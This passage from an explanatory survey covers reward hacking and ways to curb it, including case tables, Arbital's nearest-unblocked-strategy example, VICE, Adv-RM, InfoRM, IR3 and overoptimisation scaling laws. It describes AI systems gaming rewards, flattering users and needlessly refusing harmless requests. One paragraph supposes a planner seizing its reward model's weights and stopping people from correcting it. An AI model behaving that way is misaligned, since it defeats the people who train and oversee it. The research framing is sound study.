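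Part of this came from the Nerdy prompt, which asks for playful language. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins in other responses increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread from one model to the next because some rewarded responses containing goblins became training examples for later models, which then used the word more readily. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many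 examples containing these words, along with an overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This loop makes the word easier to produce, because each round of copying raises its base probability. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, a small share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data had a similar effect on later cheating. The original cause of the goblins was still a preference in the reward. OpenAI does not report how large that preference was, and it counted words without measuring whether the answers got worse. OpenAI says that one goblin in an answer can be charming. Goblins become annoying when they keep appearing across answers, which a reward that scores one response at a time cannot detect.

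### Ease or a flawed score?

The table's column on genuine instances answers, for each case, the question from the start of the section. Where the answer is yes, a difference in score cannot explain why the system produced the easy instance.

| Case | Easy instance | Would a genuine instance have scored as well? | Measured gap | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot grasping, 2017 | Hand in front of the object | Probably | None | Ease |
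| Pong, 2017 | Endless rally | Yes, but winning apparently earned little extra | Poor results; no separate figure for rallies | Flawed score |
| Three Atari games, 2018 | Loopholes in a frozen reward model | Apparently not | Predicted reward rose while the game score plummeted | Flawed score |
| Counting animals, 2023 | Number written in the picture | Probably | None | Ease |
| Objects in images, 2025 | Right objects in a poor picture | Yes | Quality fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 out of 5 | Ease or drift |
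| Drug molecules, 2019 | Molecule that one classifier overrates | Often not | Control scores lagged behind | Flawed score |
| Helpful answers, 2023 | Longer text | Only if it was also long | Much of the reward gain came from length | Flawed score, perhaps with ease |
| Reading and programming, 2024 | Persuasive wrong answer | Probably | Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1% and 18.3% | Probably ease |
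| Checked solutions, 2025 | Near-empty response | Yes | Some judges accepted up to 80% | Ease |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Flattery | Probably not | None published | Flawed score |
| Nerdy personality, 2025–26 | Creature metaphors | Often not | Word counts only | Flawed score, later helped by ease |

Among these cases, the near-empty responses are the best evidence that ease of production matters, because a real solution would have earned just as high a reward but taken far more effort. The robot hand and the written numbers fit the same explanation, but both are anecdotes. The scores alone would explain the Atari loopholes, the molecules and the flattery, whether or not they were easy to produce.

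These cases do not show how common such failures are, because researchers and companies are more likely to publish a striking failure than an uneventful training run, and most of the reports omit how many other runs went well. The cases with the best measurements also tend to be those with an independent score, such as the points in a game. In a product without such a score, an easy instance may go unnoticed until users complain.

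## Teaching the concept to exclude easy instances

When developers notice an easy instance, they can forbid it, give the learner better examples, or remove the features that made it score high. All three change the learned concept and leave the optimiser unchanged.

### Forbidding one case at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with forbidding bad cases one at a time. In its hypothetical example, an AI has human happiness as its goal. While it is weak, it organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. After an upgrade, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever it gives humans heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all drugs on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise all forced drugging by machines,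 and it plans to pay humans to do the drugging. Several penalties later, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. By the time it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 97 and household chores 5. The penalty lowers heroin to 0, but cocaine still scores 97, far above chores. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored high. Similar behaviours share most of the features that gave it a high score, so they tend to have the next-highest scores.

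According to Arbital, this happens when a system searches for anything that meets a criterion, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list the plans similar to a bad one, and there is no exact definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need an endless series of patches. Human happiness is also too complicated for such a check, and it has no exact definition.

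A labelled negative example can exclude more cases than a written penalty, because the learner may generalise from it to similar ones. AlexNet generalised this way when Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on fooling images, but their digit network did not. The number of negative examples needed therefore depends on how far the learner generalises from each one.

Paul Christiano, commenting under the entry, accepted the basic argument but doubted that sensible developers would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. He expected any design with this problem to be unworkable for many other reasons. He may be right about the most advanced systems, but developers of language models subtract length penalties from learned rewards, which doesn't address flattery.

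### Conservative concepts

Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A conservative concept does this by accepting as few objects as possible while still following a fairly simple rule. The standard example is a machine that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. A rule that accepts only the exact arrangements of atoms in those five burritos isn't simple, and it would not allow a sixth burrito. The machine needs a rule that allows small variations on the five burritos without allowing every object that differs from the five non-burritos.

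This approach can exclude marginal members of the concept as well as false positives. The simplest boundary may include a poisoned burrito, but a conservative learner may reject it, even without a list of poisons, because none of the positive examples was poisonous.

Training penalizes errors only on labelled objects, so a rule that classifies all of those correctly incurs no penalty, even if it would accept a vast number of poisoned burritos. Punishing false positives more heavily, perhaps a hundred times as much as false negatives, does not fix this.

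The plan can be conservative too. Buying ingredients and cooking them resembles how people have made burritos before, while assembling one with tiny machines does not. A planner could ask a person to approve such an unusual step. But familiar steps can also be unsafe. Heroin is an existing drug that sometimes makes people smile, so a conservative planner might still use it to produce smiles.

We can make this idea precise by comparing the inputs the system predicts with those it was trained on. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the training distribution, and $q(x)$ the predicted probability that $x$ comes next. Relying on the classifier's output for $x$ incurs an unknown, nonnegative loss $c(x)$. Suppose tests on ordinary examples show that the average loss under $p$ is at most 1.

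The system relies on the verdict with probability $u(x)$ and otherwise asks a person. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on one input. That input can then cost as much as $1/p(x)$ without raising the training average above 1, and contributes $q(x)u(x)/p(x)$ to the expected cost. To keep this at or below a limit $d$ for every input, while using the classifier as often as possible, the system sets

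$$u(x) = \min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right\}.$$

If $d = 10$ and a kind of smile makes up 1% of the training data and 5% of the predicted inputs, the system always uses the classifier. With the same $d$, if a molecular smiley has a training probability $p$ of one in a billion and a predicted probability $q$ of 50%, the system uses the classifier only once in 50 million times. The rule works well against an optimiser that concentrates on an easy instance, because this raises $q$ but not $p$.

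The rule requires an accurate prediction of the next input, and it doesn't account for decisions that change later inputs. It also treats every kind of novelty alike. If the inputs include dates, for example, every new input differs from all the old ones, and the system may ask about everything.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples* applies a similar comparison to objects the machine makes. The machine first learns a distribution $b$ over natural burritos from the examples. If it then makes burritos according to another distribution $f$, their "bits of unnaturalness" are

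$$U = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

For any nonnegative cost function, the expected cost under $f$ is at most $2^U$ times the expected cost under $b$. Suppose the equipment can print only a thousandth of natural burritos, weighted by how common they are. Sampling only from those makes each one a thousand times as likely, so $U$ is about 10 bits. If a natural burrito had a one in ten billion chance of killing somebody, a printed one would have at most a one in ten million chance.

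This guarantee is useful for one burrito but weakens quickly for many. If the machine makes a hundred burritos independently, at 2 bits of unnaturalness each, the batch has 200 bits, and the corresponding bound is far too loose to rule anything out. This is a serious weakness when the danger is a machine producing a vast number of easy instances.

The measure can also prevent useful work. Older methods might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a burrito like those from a new kind of oven, which gives the new burritos about 30 bits of unnaturalness. A dangerous burrito can have the same number, and the post offers no clear way to tell harmless from dangerous novelty. The similarity thresholds in DyRAMO involve the same trade-off.

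A commenter under the post suggested making burritos with as little information as possible relative to good recipes. The reply was that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, because most of the information in a burrito describes the random motion and arrangement of its atoms. A machine that maximises naturalness can therefore also exploit easy instances. Sampling from the natural distribution avoids this because the machine doesn't look for the single most probable burrito.

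### Christiano's objection

Christiano (2016) questioned whether developers need a special method for learning conservative concepts. He felt hopeless about relying on an AI to generalise the word "burrito" as people intend, but he distinguished this from giving the AI an evaluator that people can run. With a good evaluator, an agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can use it to earn reward, so ordinary training should already encourage caution.

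Suppose an approved burrito earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 100, and making none earns zero. An agent that assigns an unfamiliar burrito a probability $a$ of approval expects $a - 100(1-a)$ points from making it, which is positive only if $a$ is above about 99%. The agent therefore avoids doubtful burritos without any separate measure of unnaturalness, if it estimates its uncertainty well.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumes a rating machine that nobody can tamper with and that recognises poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the key question is how much more powerful the judge has to be than the burrito maker. If the judge checks 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the maker uses on each burrito, and total resource use rises by only 50%. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but said the biggest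 open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

The objection is convincing where the evaluator is good and mistakes are survivable. The score in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games was a good evaluator, but the people watching the robot hand were not. An agent trained on their judgements would have learned the wrong concept and been very confident in it.

### Learning from the optimiser's own attempts

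In ordinary classifier training, somebody has to choose the negative examples in advance. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take them from the policy instead. Their method, VICE, starts with examples of success, such as images of a block at its destination. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy acts and collects new states.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish those states from the success examples.
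3. The policy learns to reach states that the classifier finds more like successes.

If the policy finds a loophole, the loophole soon appears among the negatives and loses its high score. The policy's genuine successes also become negatives, but they resemble the positive examples. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier gives these successes a probability of about 50%, while the probability it gives a frequently visited loophole that resembles no success example approaches zero.

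The classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $p$ is a learned function that is high for actions and states associated with success, and $\pi$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p - \log \pi$. If $p$ is 0.2 and the policy takes the action 1% of the time, the reward is 3.0. If the policy takes it 20% of the time, the reward falls to zero. An action therefore becomes less attractive as the policy relies on it more, even before the classifier changes.

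Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on success examples and states visited by a random policy. A simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a goal three metres away finished 0.64 metres from the goal with VICE and 2.71 metres with the fixed classifier. When a simulated arm pushed an object, the final distances were 0.09 and 0.25. Each figure is an average of five trials on the version of the task that rewards success at every moment.

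Exploitation of the fixed classifier is probably not the only reason VICE outperformed it. On both tasks, VICE also did better than a policy that was rewarded only on reaching the goal area. Loopholes cannot explain that result, because this reward was correct. VICE's changing classifier apparently gave the robots more guidance along the way, which may also explain some of its advantage over the fixed classifier.

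VICE also pushes the policy towards successes like those in the examples, so it can exclude a marginal instance of the concept that looks different from them, but not a fake that produces the same observations as a success. It may need thousands of success examples for tasks with camera images.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of examples by having the robot ask a person. At regular intervals, the system selects the state with the highest predicted chance of success since its last question, and the person answers whether it is a success. The researchers also considered asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common method in active learning, but this did not work well. They wanted to find false positives, which are more likely among the states with the highest scores.

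They tested four versions on a real robot arm. Each task began with 80 images of success, and the results come from ten trials of each trained policy:

| Task | Questions to a person | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Policy negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
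| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The question counts apply to the versions that ask a person. On the book task, the robot collected about 19,000 states, so the person labelled roughly 0.4% of them. These are strong results for so little labelling, although ten trials of a trained policy do not show how much results vary between training runs. The simulated experiments give firmer support for combining both sources of feedback, because each method had five runs with different random seeds. The combination gave the best result on all three tasks, although policy negatives alone also solved the pushing task every time.

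The book task also has a good easy solution. The shelf had several open slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A system that produces the easiest high-scoring instance is useful once the concept excludes the easy instances people don't want.

A person can teach the classifier to exclude marginal instances by labeling examples according to the purpose of the task. In one task, a cloth had to lie over a box without wrinkles. If the person labeled examples only by whether the cloth covered the box, they would accept a crumpled cloth, and the classifier would learn to accept it too.

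Fresh labels also corrected loopholes in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, whereas R2M's automatic updates add no independent judgement.

### When the first failure is too late

All these methods can exclude an easy instance only after the optimiser produces it. That works when failures do little harm, as with a book left beside a shelf. But a capable planner may choose an action it has never tried, with a result that can't be undone.

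Reward hacking could happen even if people always gave correct labels. Suppose labels are too expensive to collect for every action, so the planner pursues a high score from a reward model that makes some mistakes far from its training data. The planner might gain access to the model's weights, use gradient ascent to find the states with the highest scores, and then work out how to reach one of them. Nobody would label that state until the plan had succeeded. If the planner expected people to correct the reward model afterwards, it might also plan to stop them, because the correction would lower the predicted reward.

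Asking people to approve plans in advance would help if they could understand the plans. Developers could also penalise states that look unlike the training data. Recognising that a state is strange is probably easier than scoring it correctly, but the planner would then optimise against the penalty too. It could avoid the penalty by preventing changes in the world, including ones that people would welcome.

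The objection holds only if the planner's model of the world is accurate in situations far beyond its experience and its reward model is still wrong in those situations. A more capable reward model might generalise just as well as the planner. The robot experiments cannot settle this, because their policies had to try an action many times before learning it.

### Searching for failures before deployment

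Developers can try to find easy instances before a normal policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to look for bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, needs an automatic sign that an answer is bad, and uses disagreement between two reward models. If $R_1$ is the model under attack and $R_2$ the other model, the attacking policy's reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

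$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average score $R_1$ gives to the initial policy's answers, $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and $C$ is large enough that the second line is always worse than the first. If $\lambda = 2$ and $T = 0$, an answer that scores 1 on $R_1$ and −2 on $R_2$ gets a reward of 5, while an answer that scores 2 on both gets −2. The reward therefore pushes the attacker toward answers that only the target model scores highly.

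The researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same question and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before reward hacking appeared.

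To test the attack, they used a large reward model as the true objective and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. Under their stricter standard, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the answer above average but the answer's true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacking policy succeeded on all 128 test questions. A policy trained in the ordinary way produced such answers on about 1% of them, even after training for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

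That difference affects how easily bad answers are produced, because many terrible answers had high scores but an ordinary policy rarely produced them. Attacks also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers had no punctuation, and others contained random text in the middle. An answer without punctuation may still be an answer, so this training can address marginal members of the concept as well as false positives.

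Its labels are imperfect, however. If $R_1$ correctly recognises an unusually good answer and $R_2$ does not, the method may teach the new model to reject that answer. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the attacking policy gets little reward for finding it. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on the attacking policy's answers, so disagreement is a much better warning sign when it is large.

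Easy instances may also remain even though the attack fails after two rounds. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a different search to produce gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, even though the model gave random text low scores. However, that model had not gone through Adv-RM.

### Removing cheap cues

Some easy instances share a feature that developers can identify, such as length. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. Developers train both, then use only the quality output for reinforcement learning.

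Suppose raters' choices imply a score of $q + 0.5w$, where $q$ is the quality of an answer and $w$ is its length in hundreds of words. Under this score, 200 words of padding add one point. If the separation of quality from length works perfectly, the policy optimises $q$ and the padding adds nothing. *ODIN* reports a better trade-off between quality and length than earlier methods, with two reinforcement learning algorithms.

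Length and quality are rarely easy to separate in real data, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. A reward model that ignored everything correlated with length would undervalue those answers. The method also does not correct for flattery or formatting unless somebody identifies and separates them too. It does address marginal members of the concept, though, since a needlessly long answer may be correct but worse than a short one.

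InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), passes each answer through an information bottleneck, an internal vector trained to keep information that helps predict human preferences and discard the rest. Developers therefore don't have to name a cue. A parameter controls how much the vector is compressed. Too little compression leaves in irrelevant details, while too much removes details that good judgements depend on.

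InfoRM's bottleneck can remove a chance pattern in the training data more easily than a cue that genuinely predicts raters' choices. If people prefer flattering answers, flattery contains information about their preferences, so the objective favours keeping it. InfoRM therefore addresses mistakes in learning from the labels more directly than mistakes in the labels themselves.

The vectors also help to detect hacking. The method measures how far an answer's vector $\mathbf{z}$ lies from those of the initial policy's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance

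$$\sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector for the initial answers and $\Sigma$ describes their spread in each direction. A difference of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as five standard deviations where it is 0.1. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal answers and formed a separate group. This is useful evidence about hacks GPT-4 could recognise, but weaker evidence about hacks that would also fool GPT-4.

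Another approach changes the training pairs. CROME, a 2025 method, creates pairs of answers that differ in a relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, and labels the better one. It also creates pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant features and labels them as ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie means a target probability of 50%, so the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers have the same score, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are two points apart. This encourages the reward model to respond to relevant differences and ignore the others, but the method depends on having the right list of relevant qualities.

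Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start with a policy that has already learned to hack. They first estimate what its training rewarded by comparing its answers with those of the base policy. The earlier formula for training under a KL penalty makes this possible. Rearranged, it gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.2$, training raised the easy answer from 5% to 94.6% and the genuine one from 0.1% to 5.1%. Leaving out the shared constant, the formula gives 0.59 for the easy answer and 0.79 for the genuine one. The difference of 0.2 matches the difference between their original scores of 1.8 and 2.0. Language models have far too many possible answers for this direct calculation, so the researchers train a neural network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a group that also contains four base-policy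 answers.

They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an internal vector as a combination of a few features, to split the estimated reward into a contribution from each feature. They treat a feature as a hacking feature if its average contribution on known hacked answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For answers that were too long, the method found 22 such features, including repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

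Finally, the researchers retrain the policy with those features removed or penalised. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning, a length penalty, InfoRM and the version that penalises the features. The first two columns come from a synthetic experiment with a known true reward, and the last two come from tests of excessive caution.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
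|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Penalising hacking features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

A refusal is easy to write and may earn a high harmlessness reward even when the request was harmless. Penalising features associated with needless refusals made those refusals less common without reducing refusals of harmful requests. The gap between proxy and true reward also shrank, which suggests that the policy did not simply switch to another equally rewarded cue, at least during this training run.

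The comparison favours Beigi and colleagues' method, which receives more information than the length penalty or InfoRM. Unlike them, it needs about 100–500 labelled examples of the hack, so developers must already know what the hack looks like. The method is applied after the policy has learned to hack, and the researchers haven't yet integrated it into training. With the right examples, it can address both false positives and marginal members, but it offers little protection against a hack that nobody has recognised.

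### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A reward model can reject every bad answer and still fail to find the best one. Suppose it ranks every pair of answers correctly, except that it chooses at random when both are in the best tenth. Only 1% of randomly selected pairs fall in that group, so its accuracy is 99.5%. With best-of-16 sampling, it returns an answer from the best tenth about 81% of the time. With 100 samples this rises above 99.99%, but drawing another thousand will not help, because the model cannot rank answers within the best tenth.

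In practice, scores near the top of the ranking are not purely random. They may depend on length or confident wording, and strong optimisation then selects for those features among otherwise good answers. Because this region matters, Beigi and colleagues checked it separately when they reconstructed rewards, and their estimates agreed with the original reward models on about 89–93% of the answers in the top tenth. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy near the top of the ranking was more informative for reinforcement learning, which also fits this concern.

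*Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on rubrics, attributes much of reward overoptimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The paper refines these criteria using the differences between strong answers to the same question.

Two answers about a common painkiller might both give the correct normal dose, but only one warns people with liver disease. A rubric that scores only the dose gives both full marks. Adding a criterion for the warning distinguishes them. The new criterion addresses a marginal member, the answer without the warning, which is correct but less useful to the person asking.

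Comparing excellent answers can reveal only the differences among them, so if none contains a fabricated citation, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against fabrication. A policy may also learn to include a sentence for each criterion without making the answer better as a whole. Rubrics therefore work best alongside a search for bad answers with high scores.

### Finding out that a concept is ambiguous

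Labels often fit several concepts that developers have no reason to distinguish until the features behind them stop occurring together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes training images in which smiling people appear with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI that rewards "happy" images can rely on the face or the word. Once it can change the words, it can put "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person.

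Armstrong calls extending the original concept to such cases "concept extrapolation". When the AI notices that faces and words no longer go together, it should produce several candidate rewards instead of continuing to use one that happened to fit. In this example, one candidate would reward smiling faces and another the word "happy". A person who sees an unsmiling face with the word "happy" can then choose between them by labeling that one example.

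In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn turned a similar idea into a training method called DivDis. It trains several classifiers that agree with the existing labels but make different predictions on unlabelled examples, then uses a small amount of further information to select one. The classifiers' disagreements are therefore visible before a concept is chosen.

The number of candidates is a problem. Armstrong's interview gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled data, the digits are either both zero or both one. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the digits can vary separately. If the unlabelled images instead mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it would become useful to divide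 the images into different features.

So the method works only if the unlabelled data, or the AI's own model of the world, contains cases that separate the concepts. Ordinary photographs contain no molecular smileys, but a capable AI might imagine such cases and ask a person to label them. The person could then label a plan before the AI carried it out, which answers part of the planner objection, provided the AI presents the case honestly and the person understands it.

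Armstrong is fairly hopeful about the hardest version of the problem. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, "produce videos like these" will always fit the data at least as well as "make people happy". But he strongly believes, though he has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world could also find the second interpretation without much difficulty, since actual happy people explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

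When asking is impractical, a cautious system could give each object the lowest score it gets under any candidate. In the image example, an unsmiling person with the word "happy" would get a low score because the image scores low under the face candidate. A smiling person with the word would satisfy both candidates, but so would a person with the word whose face was wired into a permanent smile. The system would exclude this marginal member only if another candidate represented the person's happiness.

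Some ambiguities remain even after the system finds every relevant candidate. Armstrong's example is temperature, which once covered both how hot something felt and what physicists now define through energy and entropy. Both later concepts are legitimate successors to the old one. If people's labels never had to distinguish two such meanings, a learner can show that the meanings differ, but people still have to decide which one they want.

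## Limiting how hard the concept is optimised

Retraining a learned concept removes only the easy instances that a person or an automatic search has found. Developers can also accept that some errors remain and limit how strongly they optimise the policy for the score, which Wang and colleagues call controlling optimisation amplification. A sensible limit depends on how the true objective changes as this optimisation increases.

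### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this with people requires many new judgements at every level of optimisation pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counts as the true objective. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

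They expressed optimisation pressure as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence depends only on $n$, provided that every individual answer is rare. Let $u$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

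$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the base policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ (the paper writes $\alpha$ and $\beta$) differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ is the gain from moving away from the base policy, and $b$ determines how quickly further movement undoes it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a turning point at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. With the made-up coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score develops as follows:

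| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. Halving $b$ would double the highest gold score and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats.

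Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is strong evidence for the shape of the curve in their experiment, but the curve describes averages over many questions, and single questions can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so even the gold model is only a rough substitute for human judgment.

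Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true value mainly to answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. The optimiser's curse alone can't explain the decline, because independent, normally distributed errors slow the rise in true value but never reverse it.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell as size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at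 nearly the same divergence for both.

The same divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimisation pressure under different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to change the scores by a similar amount, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score.

### Later replications

The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are small and weak by present standards, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it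 worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per question. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The pattern still held, though less closely, when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

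They also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new question. A policy with a budget of 2 nats can therefore gain at most $2\sigma$, however good its reward model is. With an unlimited budget and $p = 0.01$, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about $2.9\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

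Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theorem supports only part of this advice, because it shows that extra divergence eventually stops helping but not that it does harm. The proxy in their proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The decline in true reward in real experiments must therefore come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

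In both gold-model studies, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore leaves out failures like the robot hand's, which fooled the evaluators themselves.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The simplest limits are to stop training early and to add a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It also raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

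The penalty did better in the *Flow-GRPO* image experiments, where it preserved image quality without reducing accuracy. A penalty may do more than early stopping when a policy can earn the same reward in many ways, because it favours the ways closest to the base policy. In the image experiments, these also produced better-looking images.

Either limit requires someone to decide how far to optimise, and stopping too early gives up real improvements. In an experiment, the gold score shows when true quality starts to fall, but developers of a real product have only the proxy score, which keeps rising after that point. They need fresh human judgements during training, or a limit based on earlier runs.

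### When errors have heavy tails

Even a small divergence can allow a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned score as true value plus error, and shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

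Suppose a policy copies the base policy, except that with probability $10/t$ it gives an answer whose error is at least $t$. These answers add about 10 points or more to its average score, whatever $t$ is. The divergence depends on how rare they were in the base policy:

| $t$ | How often the new policy gives such an answer | KL if the base probability is $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL if the base probability is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
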